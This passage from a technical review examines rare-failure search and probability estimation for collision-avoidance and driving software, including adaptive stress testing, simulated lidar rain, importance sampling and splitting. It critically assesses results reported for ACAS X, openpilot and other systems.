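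Lee and colleagues tried this on a prototype of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system that a standards body accepted in 2018 as the successor to TCAS. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. In several of the failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot takes to respond to the first instruction, so the instruction was wrong by the time the pilot obeyed it. With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, all three aircraft received the same climb instruction, a flaw the developers already knew about.

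A variant of the method is relevant to the changed-system objection. It runs two simulators from the same seeds, one with the new software and one with the old, and rewards the search for finding failures that occur only with the new software. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found 10 in which ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't. When they reversed the roles, they found 22 in which only TCAS failed. A developer could use this method to compare each release with the previous one.

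### Rain added to recorded drives

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. It tested the car's decisions, with a collision counting as a failure. *How Do We Fail?* (Delecki, Itkina and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to perception, where a failure is a badly wrong estimate of where other vehicles are or where they are going.

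The system had three parts. PointPillars, a neural network, divides the lidar points into vertical columns and draws a box around each object it detects. AB3DMOT links these boxes from one scan to the next into tracks, using a Kalman filter to combine each object's predicted position with its new measurement. CoverNet, another neural network, predicts each moving vehicle's path by choosing from a fixed set of paths. All three were common baselines at the time, and newer detectors are now far more accurate.

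The recordings came from nuScenes, a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Delecki and colleagues used 123 clear-weather scenes from its validation set, each 20 seconds long with 20 lidar scans a second. They added rain with software introduced in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)* (2021). The software takes a clear-weather scan and a rain rate, then randomly removes some points, shifts others and adds false returns from raindrops, following the physics of light scattering. Delecki and colleagues modified it to output the probability of each random result.

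The researchers counted a tracking failure when a vehicle's estimated position was more than 2 metres off or the system lost the track. They counted a prediction failure when CoverNet's five most confident paths all ended more than 15 metres from the vehicle's true position. They ignored any failure that also happened without rain. They chose these thresholds themselves and say manufacturers and policymakers should set them in practice.

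The search could choose rain rates of 20, 30 and 40 millimetres an hour in the heavy-rain tests, and 5, 10 and 15 in the light-rain tests. It ran for up to 2,000 iterations per scene. The two baselines were random search, with the same number of iterations, and an adversarial attack.

| Method | Scenes with a failure | Points removed from the affected vehicle | Points moved or removed in the whole scan | Observations of the vehicle before failure |
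|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 69.1% | 8.1% | 0.11% | 5.8 |
| Heavy rain, adaptive stress testing | 51.2% | 0.041% | 4.1% | 7.5 |
| Heavy rain, random search | 25.1% | 0.047% | 3.9% | 12.2 |
| Light rain, adaptive stress testing | 31.7% | 0.027% | 4.0% | 8.6 |
| Light rain, random search | 22.1% | 0.031% | 3.5% | 13.9 |

In heavy rain, adaptive stress testing found a failure in 63 of the 123 scenes, about twice as many as random search. In light rain the gap was much smaller. The comparison slightly favours adaptive stress testing, which took 90 minutes per scene on a desktop computer, while random search took 60. With equal time, random search could have made about 3,000 attempts instead of 2,000. Unlike in the aircraft tests, the penalty for a run without a failure was a fixed number, so the program had no measure of how close a run had come to a failure.

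The share of points removed is surprisingly small, at 0.041%, or about one in 2,500. Many cars return fewer than 2,500 points in a whole scan, so missing points can't explain most of these failures. The false returns and distance errors in the simulated rain probably caused more of them.

Every failure in the table was a tracking failure, because the system lost or misplaced a vehicle before its prediction could go badly wrong. Delecki and colleagues therefore reran the light-rain tests and counted only prediction failures. Adaptive stress testing found them in 29.3% of scenes and random search in 21.9%. In one scene, the recording car is waiting at a traffic light when the vehicle to its left pulls away. The added rain makes that vehicle appear to turn right, across the front of the waiting car. An autonomous car responding to this error might brake hard unnecessarily.

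### Deliberate attacks and likely disturbances

The adversarial attack found failures in the most scenes, but it works quite differently from rain. It uses the detector's internal features to identify the lidar points that matter most for recognising an object, and deletes them until the detector makes a mistake. Delecki and colleagues confined the attack to points on other vehicles to keep the computation manageable, so it disturbed little of the whole scan. On the affected vehicle, it removed about 200 times the share of points that the heavy-rain search did.

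They showed the difference most clearly in a simpler test on one hand-picked vehicle turning left. This test had no rain. Each lidar point on the vehicle had a 10% chance of disappearing, independently of the others. If n of m points disappear, the probability of that exact pattern is

0.1^n × 0.9^(m−n).

Each additional missing point makes the pattern nine times less likely, so the likeliest failure is the one with the fewest missing points. At first the search removed points in every scan, but eventually it found that removing 15 points from the front of the vehicle in the third scan was enough to cause a failure. The detector then estimated the vehicle's heading almost 180 degrees wrong, and CoverNet predicted that it would drive in the opposite direction. The attack removed 112 points, some in every scan, and the system never detected the vehicle at all. The system predicts no path for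 an undetected vehicle, which is why the attack found no prediction failures in the main tests.

Attacks remain useful for studying sabotage, even of newer detectors. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared two recent detectors with two older ones. On undisturbed nuScenes scans, the recent FocalFormer3D scored 70.5 for average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, and the older PointPillars scored 35.9. Yet they concluded that the recent detectors are as vulnerable to attack as the older ones. The damage depended heavily on the kind of attack. For CenterPoint, one of the older detectors, average precision on cars fell by 65.5% when an attack shifted points, by 15.1% when it deleted them and by only 3.9% when it added them. These figures can't be used to predict how the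 detectors would perform in rain, because the attacks are designed to do harm and don't account for how likely each change is to occur naturally.

### What the recordings and the rain leave out

Delecki and colleagues' test was open-loop. The car follows its recorded path however wrong its perception becomes, and the other drivers never react to it. The test counts losing track of a distant car behind the same as losing one directly ahead. Some of the failures would surely have been harmless, but the test can't show which. In later road tests by Lambertenghi and colleagues, some lidar disturbances that barely reduced detections caused collisions, which suggests that nobody should guess which failures are harmless. To find failures of openpilot, a highway driving program, in rain and glare, testers used a closed-loop simulator.

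Delecki and colleagues chose the rain rates themselves rather than drawing them from a climate record. The probability in the search describes how raindrops scatter the laser pulses once it is raining, and leaves out how often it rains that hard in Boston or Singapore. The method also treats the disturbance in each scan as independent of the last, whereas water on the sensor's cover would affect many scans in a row.

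A rain rate is also a crude description of rain, so two tests at "40 millimetres an hour" may be quite different. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the artificial rain that testers spray onto real sensors. At one facility, settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres an hour produced measured averages of 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. They also cite an experiment in which the number of lidar points on a target fell as the rain setting increased, then partly recovered at 120 millimetres an hour, apparently because different nozzles had changed the size and spread of the drops.

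The clearest evidence that simulated weather can mislead comes from snow. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, ran five lidar detectors, including PointPillars, on two sets of recordings from real snowfall. Detection improved as snow got heavier, whereas simulations of airborne snow typically predict that it gets steadily worse. The snowflakes did impair detection, at least in the set with the heavier snow, where filtering them out raised average precision by a mean of 6.72%. But vehicles in heavier snow returned more lidar points, probably because the snow on them made them bigger and reflected laser light better than smooth paint does.

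Yang and Bos studied only cars, and they don't claim that snow is good for lidar in general. Still, a simulation with only falling snow would have shown the opposite trend. LISA has a similar gap for rain. It adds drops to the air in a recording made on a dry day, so the road and the cars stay dry. Real rain wets them, which may make detection easier or harder than in the simulation, so the representativeness objection applies here too.

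### Newer sensors and detectors in bad weather

Most of the recent work measures average accuracy under chosen conditions instead of searching for the most likely failure. Much of it examines whether a second sensor can compensate for degraded lidar. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) tested BEVFusion, a network that combines camera and lidar data, while blocking up to 90% of the lidar input. With a clear camera image, the combination detected objects more reliably than lidar alone. Some of the failures that Delecki and colleagues found might therefore disappear in a car that also used cameras, if the camera image stayed clear in the rain.

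Combining sensors doesn't always help. *CLIFE* (2026) tracked road users from the roadside with a camera, a lidar and both together. In sunshine, the combination had the best tracking score, 78.6 against 76.4 for lidar alone. In light rain, lidar alone did best, with 70.1. Lidar alone scored lower under cloud than in rain, at 60.1, because it missed small or partly hidden pedestrians. The mix of road users evidently affected the scores more than the weather did, and Yang and Bos found the same kind of confounding in snow.

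Radar is the usual remedy for heavy rain. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) argues for it because lidar methods, even improved ones, often do poorly when weather badly corrupts the scan. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) tested the idea in the simulator CARLA, using LISA to add the effects of rain and fog, which CARLA's own lidar does not model. But it did not add weather effects to the simulated radar, so the test partly assumes its conclusion. Xia and colleagues note that raindrops can scatter and weaken radar signals too, although less severely.

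A slow detector can be as dangerous as an inaccurate one. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues made small changes to nuScenes scans so that PointPillars and CenterPoint would report more objects and take longer to process them. Average processing time rose by up to 11.5 milliseconds. A driving system that receives ten scans a second has to drop any scan that takes longer than 100 milliseconds to process. The share of dropped scans rose by 9%, which led to large errors in the predicted paths. Rain also adds false returns to a scan, though these tests did not cover weather. Delecki and colleagues' replay waited for the perception system to finish each scan before moving on, so it could not have revealed failures caused by slow processing.

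### Likeliest does not mean frequent

The likeliest failure can be a very unusual event. Suppose the vehicle returns 100 points in the test where each lidar point has a 10% chance of disappearing. The likeliest single pattern is that none disappear, but the chance of that is only 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000. A typical scan loses around ten points. Any particular set of ten missing points is about 3.5 billion times less likely than none missing, but there are some 17 trillion such sets, so losing ten points is far more likely than losing none.

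The search found a sequence in which the vehicle loses no points in the first two scans and 15 in the third. This may well be the most likely failing sequence, but most failures under this model would look messier, and the search doesn't add up their probabilities.

The 51.2% is the share of scenes in which a search of up to 2,000 iterations found at least one failure, not a failure rate, and a longer search could only raise it. The two measures can differ greatly. In the aircraft tests, adaptive stress testing found near-collisions in 18% of encounters. When engineers ran plain simulations of about six million encounters from the same traffic model, with a later version of ACAS X, near-collisions occurred in 0.017%, about a thousandth of the 18%.

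The program may not find the most likely failure. Tree search is guaranteed to find the best sequence only if it runs forever, and Koren and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning reached likelier failures with fewer simulations. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, reported that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, including crashes that no driver could have avoided. When they changed the reward to steer the search towards other types, it found a wider range. A tester who relies on the original reward could easily miss a region of failures.

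The ranking by likelihood is also only as accurate as the model behind it. In some of the simulated near-collisions that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards another aircraft. They judged these cases even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive an early traffic alert and the simulated ones didn't.

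## Highway driving software: estimating the probability of a crash

In two linked experiments, researchers not only searched for failures in highway driving software but also tried to estimate their probability. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues tested a neural network that steers from camera images. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested openpilot, a driver-assistance program from Comma AI that owners had installed in more than 4,500 vehicles.

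Both experiments were closed-loop and had much the same set-up. The car under test drove along a simulated highway with five other vehicles. The researchers scored each run by its lowest time to collision, which is the time two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. For example, a car 20 metres behind a lorry and gaining on it at 5 metres a second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. A run counts as dangerous if its score is below a chosen threshold, and the researchers aimed to estimate the probability of a dangerous run under the base distribution.

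The base distribution combined US Department of Transportation recordings of human highway driving with the researchers' own choices. O'Kelly and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the recorded drivers, using a second network trained to distinguish the imitations from the recordings. They repeated the training several times, then fitted a normal distribution to the 404 numbers in the last layer of the resulting networks. Each draw from that distribution gives a slightly different style of driving. In the openpilot tests, all five other cars in a run shared the same draw, so no run mixed cautious drivers with reckless ones.

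The researchers chose the starting positions and speeds themselves. In the 2018 study, all six vehicles started within the same 40 metres of road, at 10 to 20 metres a second. That is close together even for a multi-lane highway, and it probably makes dangerous runs more common than in ordinary traffic.

### The cross-entropy method

The camera network had the same design as DAVE-2, and a second network used lidar to control the car's speed. O'Kelly and colleagues also tested a version that used only lidar, and they tuned their method on it because its simulations ran about 15 times faster.

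That method, the cross-entropy method, builds a proposal distribution for importance sampling in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal distribution and simulate them. For the camera network, a batch was 1,000 runs.
2. Rank the runs by time to collision and keep the worst 1%, which here means ten runs.
3. Weight each of the ten by p(x)/q(x), as in any importance sampling.
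4. Find the distribution under which the ten weighted runs would have been most probable, and move most of the way towards it. If the trailing car in those runs averaged 18 metres a second instead of the usual 15, the next batch will centre on a speed close to 18.
5. Repeat. After 20 rounds, take the best proposal distribution found, draw a large new sample from it and calculate the weighted estimate.

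The name comes from step 4, which chooses the new proposal distribution that minimises cross-entropy, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts samples from another.

The danger threshold tightens automatically with each round. In the first round, the worst 1% may only be runs in which two cars came within two seconds of each other. The next batch contains more of these runs, so its worst 1% is more dangerous. The rounds continue until the worst 1% reaches the real threshold.

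The resulting proposal distributions are intuitive. The other cars boxed in the car under test, the cars behind it drove 20% faster, and lane changes and hard braking became more frequent. For the camera network, the method produced up to 18 times as many dangerous runs as random sampling from the base distribution.

An 18-fold increase is useful, but dangerous runs were originally so rare, at around one in 10,000, that well over 99% of the runs were still uneventful. O'Kelly and colleagues had deliberately restricted how far the proposal distribution could move, partly to keep the other drivers realistic and partly to avoid extreme weights. A scenario's weight is a product over more than 400 random quantities, so even small shifts in each one can make the weight enormous or close to zero.

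### Were the estimates too low?

O'Kelly and colleagues estimated the probability of a dangerous run twice, once from 50,000 runs drawn from the learned proposal distribution and once from about as many random runs drawn from the base distribution. The table gives the estimates as dangerous runs per 100,000, with standard errors. The paper's caption mislabels these as results for the non-vision network. The last two columns are calculated from the published estimates and errors.

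| Threshold | Cross-entropy method | Random sampling | Dangerous runs in the random sample | Gap, in combined standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 | about 6 | 1.1 |
| 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 | about 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 | about 23 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 s | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 | about 36 | 1.3 |

The cross-entropy estimate is lower at every threshold, and at 0.24 seconds it is less than half the random-sampling estimate. Chance could account for most of this, since three of the gaps are little more than one standard error. The four rows are also not independent, because a run that falls below 0.22 seconds counts in all of them. A random sample with unusually many such runs would therefore give estimates that are too high in every row.

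The 0.24-second row is harder to attribute to chance. If the true rate were 19 per 100,000, a random sample of this size should contain about ten such runs, and this one contained about 23. But this is the most striking of four rows, and the figure of 19 also has some error.

The lidar-only network allows a better check, because its simulations were fast enough for 1.3 million random runs. The cross-entropy estimate was 60% higher than the estimate from those runs at the rarest threshold, which is within its error. It was 12% to 19% lower at the other three thresholds, and the largest of those gaps was again 2.5 standard errors.

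The form of the proposal distribution is a reason to expect low estimates. Each quantity in it has a single peak and varies independently of the others, so the distribution can concentrate on only one cluster of scenarios. For example, it can favour cars that cut in from the left or cars that cut in from the right, but it can't put a separate peak on each. Each round also uses ten runs to set hundreds of parameters.

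Between 0.24 and 0.25 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate rises by 26 per 100,000 and its standard error more than quadruples. By the usual standard error formula, at least one run in that band must have had a weight above 3, which means the proposal distribution produced that kind of scenario less than a third as often as the base distribution did. The search had therefore made some dangerous scenarios rarer. This one was sampled by luck, and any similar scenarios that were never sampled would not be reflected in the estimate or its standard error.

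So the results in the table could be due to chance or to a partly missed failure region, which would also fit the lidar results. O'Kelly and colleagues described their estimate as better calibrated than the one from random sampling. Its standard error is smaller at three of the four thresholds, but a missed region also makes it smaller.

None of these figures is exactly a crash probability. The simulator measured time to collision from the centre of the car under test and stopped the run when the bodies of two vehicles touched, so even a crash scores above zero. The centre of a car is about 0.9 metres from its side but more than 2 metres from its bumper. At a closing speed of 4 metres a second, a sideswipe therefore scores about 0.2 seconds and a rear-end crash more than 0.5. O'Kelly and colleagues noticed that their dangerous runs included many sideswipes for this reason. Their published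 video clips include crashes that scored 0.30, 0.42 and 0.56 seconds, which the table leaves out. They also include a run that scored 0.23 seconds without a crash.

### Openpilot and adaptive multilevel splitting

Openpilot was a harder and more realistic target. By 2019 it had driven more than 10 million miles on public highways, with a human driver supervising. Its neural networks estimate the positions of lanes and other vehicles from a camera, and a conventional planner then computes a path.

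Norden and colleagues had to modify the program to test it. Its networks normally ran on the processor of a dashboard camera, so they wrote a substitute camera driver that supplied images from the simulator CARLA. They also made components that usually run in parallel run one at a time, which made runs more repeatable. The simulator took over low-level steering and throttle control. The tested program was therefore close but not identical to the one in owners' cars.

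They also changed the sampling method. The cross-entropy method has to assume a shape for the proposal distribution, whereas adaptive multilevel splitting doesn't. It breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones. If L₁, L₂ and so on are thresholds of decreasing time to collision, ending at 0.1 seconds, then

P(below 0.1) = P(below L₁) × P(below L₂, given below L₁) × … × P(below 0.1, given below the previous threshold).

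Suppose each threshold is set so that half of the runs that passed the previous one also pass it. The probability of passing all thirteen thresholds is then 0.5¹³, or about one in 8,000. A few hundred runs are enough to estimate a probability of one half, so all thirteen estimates together need only several thousand runs.

The difficulty is getting a sample of runs below L₁, which is needed to estimate how many of them also fall below L₂. The method starts with a set of random scenarios, 450 in the openpilot tests. It simulates them all, discards a fixed share, starting with the safest, and sets the first threshold at the cutoff. It then replaces the discarded scenarios with copies of the survivors and makes small random changes to each copy, such as moving a car back a little or lowering the sun. It keeps a change only if the run stays below the threshold, and it favours changes that are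 likely under the base distribution. After enough changes, the copies are roughly a random sample of all the runs below the threshold, and the next round can begin. The thresholds are called "adaptive" because each depends on the runs so far.

The advantage of splitting over plain simulation grows as failures get rarer. If p is the failure probability, the relative variance of the estimate grows in proportion to 1/p with plain simulation, but only with the logarithm of 1/p with splitting. For p = 0.0001, 1/p is 10,000 and its natural logarithm is about 9.

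Splitting can still miss a failure region because the copies all descend from the survivors of earlier rounds. If every survivor is a rainy run, the method can reach failures in sunshine only through many small changes, and some of the scenarios along the way may be too safe to pass the threshold. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples and how freely the changes let them move limit which kinds of failure the method finds.

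For openpilot, splitting did better than random sampling for events with a probability below about one in 1,000, and worse for more common events. At 0.1 seconds it reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten. Norden and colleagues then trained a neural network to generate new scenarios similar to the failures splitting had found, and used it as a proposal distribution for importance sampling. The resulting estimate had about a hundredth of the variance of random sampling, even when random sampling was given a budget that covered both stages.

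### One failure in 1,250 miles

Norden and colleagues measured time to collision between the outlines of the vehicles, which avoids the earlier problem with using the centre of the car. They counted a run as a failure if this time fell below 0.1 seconds, so failures include extremely close calls as well as crashes. About one run in 10,000 failed.

The conversion to distance uses the average speed of about 20 metres a second. A run lasted up to ten seconds, so it covered about 200 metres, and ten thousand runs cover 2,000 kilometres, or roughly 1,250 miles.

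The researchers checked the estimate against about 160,000 random runs. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, these runs would include about 16 failures, so the check has an error of around 25%. That is precise enough to support an estimate of "roughly one in 10,000". The larger uncertainty is whether the simulated driving resembles real driving.

At one failure per 1,250 miles, openpilot would have had about 8,000 failures in its first 10 million miles, yet Norden and colleagues knew of no publicly discussed incidents. Both could be true because real drivers take over from the software. Comma AI had reported about one takeover per hour, and a car travelling at 20 metres a second needs about 28 hours to cover 1,250 miles. Drivers were therefore intervening far more often than the simulated car failed, and many of the failures might never have developed on a real road. The researchers also listed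 takeover rates reported by other companies, from one per 1,000 miles for Nuro to one per 11,000 for Waymo, but warned against reading much into them because companies don't share a standard for when a driver should take over.

The simulated weather is a more serious problem. Norden and colleagues set its ranges themselves instead of taking them from recordings, and their formulas imply that rain is falling in about 42% of runs. The sun is equally likely to be at any height from the horizon to directly overhead, and it is never night. Since rain and low sun were involved in the failures, a different choice of weather would have changed the estimate. The figure of 1,250 miles applies to the 2019 version of openpilot under these assumed weather conditions.

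### When the planner discounts the camera's uncertainty

The failures fell into four groups, defined by weather (direct sunlight or rain) and the cars' relative speed (low or high). Crashes were glancing at low relative speed and violent at high relative speed. Under the researchers' model, a typical failure in rain was about twice as likely as one in sunlight, though that comparison also depends on the weather they chose.

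At first, these all looked like failures of perception. In one run, rain led the camera networks to misjudge the edges of the lane. In another, the car rear-ended a blue car while the sun was shining into the camera.

Openpilot's internal data showed that the failures in sunlight were more complicated than that. In one such crash, the perception software located the car ahead with little uncertainty until the sun blinded the camera. Its estimate of the position then became very uncertain, and the software reported this correctly. The planner, however, gave too little weight to the uncertainty and worked mainly from the average of the possible positions. That average had moved well forward, so the road ahead looked clearer, and the car accelerated and hit the vehicle in front.

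Neither component had broken down. The networks correctly indicated high uncertainty, and the planner found a path that was safe for the position it received. Testing either one alone would probably not have revealed the fault. An accuracy test of the networks would have recorded a poor position estimate in glare, which is unsurprising, and a test of the planner with good position estimates would have found nothing wrong. Norden and colleagues suggested improving the camera networks' performance in bad weather and making the planner more cautious when uncertainty is high. The second change could help in any conditions that degrade the networks' estimates, including untested ones.

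They acknowledged several limits of the test. Most cars with openpilot also have radar, which might have prevented some of these crashes, but CARLA had no radar model at the time. Openpilot also monitors whether the driver is paying attention and disengages if not, and the simulation left that out. Above all, the estimate is biased if the base distribution is wrong.

On this last point, they replied that the search finds dangerous scenarios efficiently even when the base distribution is inaccurate. That is true, and the glare crash is a good example, since its value to an engineer doesn't depend on how often it happens. But this only supports using the method to find failures, not the figure of 1,250 miles or the ranking of rain above sunlight.

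### Replacing hard thresholds with gradual ones

Splitting makes a sharp distinction at each threshold, which discards useful information about the runs that fall just short. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the thresholds with a gradual penalty. Each stage samples scenarios in proportion to

p(x) × exp(−β × d(x)),

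where p(x) is the scenario's probability under the base distribution and d(x) is how far the run is from counting as a failure, with zero for runs that fail. When β is zero, this is simply the base distribution. As β increases, safe runs fade out until almost only failures remain. The failure probability is again a product of ratios, one for each step. To estimate each ratio, the method uses a "bridge", an intermediate distribution that overlaps with the stages on either side of it.

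The method also uses gradients, which indicate how to change a scenario to make it more dangerous, and trains neural networks to reshape the space of scenarios so that samples can move more easily within awkwardly shaped clusters.

Sinha and colleagues compared the methods with equal numbers of simulator runs, between 50,000 and 100,000. Their published errors correspond to these typical relative errors, over ten trials:

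| Problem | True failure probability | Random sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing, design 1 | 0.000023 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket landing, design 2 | 0.00024 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| MountainCar | 0.000016 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Car racing, network A | about 0.000025 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| Car racing, network B | about 0.00001 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

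Splitting worked very well on the rockets, where the random quantities were gusts of wind. It did worse than random sampling on MountainCar, a toy problem in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill. The failing scenarios in MountainCar form a thin, sharply curved region, so a small random change to one usually moves it outside the region.

MountainCar also shows that a mathematical guarantee may not hold if the proof's assumptions change even slightly. Other researchers had formally verified that its neural network would always reach a good score from a range of starting positions if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, and the network failed about 16 times in a million.

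The racing problems are the closest to learned perception because both networks drove from images. Splitting barely improved on random sampling, and even the best method had typical errors of 35% and 48%. These errors measure only the scatter between trials, because Sinha and colleagues considered their reference values too uncertain to compare against. The errors therefore don't show whether the estimates were consistently too low.

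The two racing networks had almost identical average scores, 903 and 899, but network A had a catastrophically bad race about two and a half times as often as network B. Network A also failed in two distinct ways, while B failed in only one. The average scores alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer B.

### Tests with known answers

Checking the doubts about the 2018 table required problems where the researchers already knew the true probability. Two studies from 2024 used such problems, and the cross-entropy method did badly in both.

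Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, simulated a car changing lanes on a highway over four seconds. They represented the car's lidar detector, a version of PointPillars, with a perception error model, which statistically imitates the detector's mistakes. They tested four traffic rules written in signal temporal logic, so each run had a robustness score, and used 100,000 random runs to estimate the true probability of breaking each rule.

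| Rule | True probability of a violation | Cross-entropy method | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.0091 | 0.000007 | 0.0088 |
| Don't brake unnecessarily | 0.0020 | 8 × 10⁻²² | 0.0015 |
| Don't hold up traffic | 0.0036 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0047 |
| Don't drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.000048 | 0 | 0.00035 |

For the second rule, the cross-entropy estimate is too low by a factor of more than a billion billion. On the third rule, the method found more and more failures over successive rounds, but its estimate of their probability kept falling. Innes and Ramamoorthy concluded that the method had concentrated on a small set of very unlikely failures. Counting failures would therefore have misled a tester about the method's progress.

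Their own method is a form of splitting that can restart a run partway through. A monitor updates the robustness score at every time step. When a run crosses the current threshold, say 2.3 seconds in, the method copies it up to that moment and simulates only the remainder again, with new random errors. This suits driving, where many failures build up over several seconds from small mistakes. A copy keeps the mistakes already made, so it needs only a few more to end in failure.

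Splitting came close to the true probabilities for three of the rules, but its estimates varied widely. For unnecessary braking, it estimated 0.0015, give or take 0.0021. For the rule broken least often, its estimate was about seven times too high, though the true value is uncertain because only about five violations occurred in 100,000 random runs. The results also depended on how many runs the method discarded in each round. If it discarded too many or too few, all the remaining runs could end up with the same score, and the method could not continue.

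The comparison with random sampling favors splitting, which used more simulation. Random sampling had 250 runs and found no violations of the three rarer rules. Splitting started with 250 runs, then discarded and re-simulated 25 in each round. Reaching a probability of 0.002 while keeping 90% of the runs each round takes about 59 rounds, or nearly 1,500 extra partial runs. The cross-entropy method had 2,500 runs, so a lack of runs doesn't explain its failure.

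*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* gives the clearest example of a missed failure region. A controller keeps a pendulum upright while random forces push it, and it fails if the pendulum tips too far to either side. The cross-entropy method learned to push in only one direction. Its estimates of the failure probability were 54% too low on average, roughly the error expected from missing one of two equally likely kinds of failure. The estimates varied by only about five percentage points across ten trials, so repeating the test would have made the wrong answer look more reliable.

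The remedy in that study was to make the proposal distribution depend on the current state. At each step, a neural network uses that state to skew the next disturbance. If the pendulum is leaning left or right, the disturbance tends to push it further that way, so one network can cover both kinds of failure. Its average error was 4% on the pendulum, and no more than 6% on a pedestrian crossing and two aircraft problems. But none of these systems interpreted camera images. The aircraft collision test, for example, assumed perfect perception.

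Another remedy, which Arief and colleagues also recommended, is to use a mixture of proposal distributions. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained several proposals and weighted each run using its probability under the whole mixture. If the base distribution is one of M equal components, no weight can exceed M, which limits how erratic the estimate can be. The limit doesn't ensure that any run reaches a second failure region. In the earlier example of a car that fails both at dusk and in fog, the weights were limited in this way, and nearly every batch still missed the fog failures.

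### Estimators in 2025 and 2026

Research on problems with several failure regions has continued, mostly using mathematical test problems. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses proposal distributions with heavier tails, which produce extreme scenarios more often. In one of its tests, adaptive methods still tend to miss the third of three failure regions as failures get rarer, even though the problem has only two random quantities. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines a mixture of proposal distributions with a series of thresholds like those in splitting. It gave accurate estimates for probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000, and its advantage over other methods grew as failures became rarer. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026)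 adds guarantees that hold for a limited number of samples, similar to certified upper bounds.

The rarest events studied in this line of work are now in language models. Hongseok Namkoong, who worked on the 2018 highway experiment, co-wrote *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). The method alters a language model's weights until a rare output becomes common, uses the altered model as the proposal distribution, and corrects for the difference between the two models. The highway experiment similarly shifted the weights of the network that drove the other cars, but on a small scale. Yang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion.

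In *From Research to Practice* (2026), practitioners who were asked about research on testing automated driving said they already used techniques similar to splitting. They named the large number of quantities in a driving scenario as the main limitation. This fits the experiments, in which the methods did best on problems with few random quantities or simple failure regions.

Failures in commercial driving software can be hard to find. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of an automated truck from Torc Robotics as another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck on a highway. They added random errors to the position that the planner received for that vehicle. The truck never crashed in 2,000 random runs, whereas a simple driver model that researchers often use crashed in 40% of its runs. By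 the 3/n rule, the truck's probability of failure in this one scenario could still be as high as 0.15%.

Adaptive stress testing then caused a crash in about 95% of 300 runs, but nearly all the crashes followed the same pattern. A second method, which trains a generative network on increasingly dangerous runs, caused only nine crashes in 300 runs. Its position errors, however, were far more likely and more varied. In four of the nine crashes, the truck could not have stopped in time. Warner and colleagues blamed the planner for the other five.

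Despite the title, they didn't calculate a failure probability, and neither the 95% nor the nine in 300 is a crash rate. Even a properly weighted estimate would have been hard to interpret, because the position errors were based on the loosest accuracy a sensor specification might allow, not on measurements of the truck's sensors. A truck with better sensors should do at least as well, so the test can support a cautious claim only about the errors and scenario it covers.

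The most complete recent estimate is for Autoware.Universe, an open-source program for driverless cars. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested it on simulated city streets instead of a highway. They estimated 0.003 crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers.

The researchers paid far more attention to the base distribution than those who ran the earlier experiments. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* that the simulated drivers sometimes briefly fail to notice a nearby vehicle. The researchers adjusted how often such errors happen until the mix of simulated crashes matched the mix in police reports as closely as possible. With only human drivers, the simulation then produced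 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. This agreement is partly a result of tuning the simulation to crash data, but the openpilot researchers reported no comparison with real crash rates.

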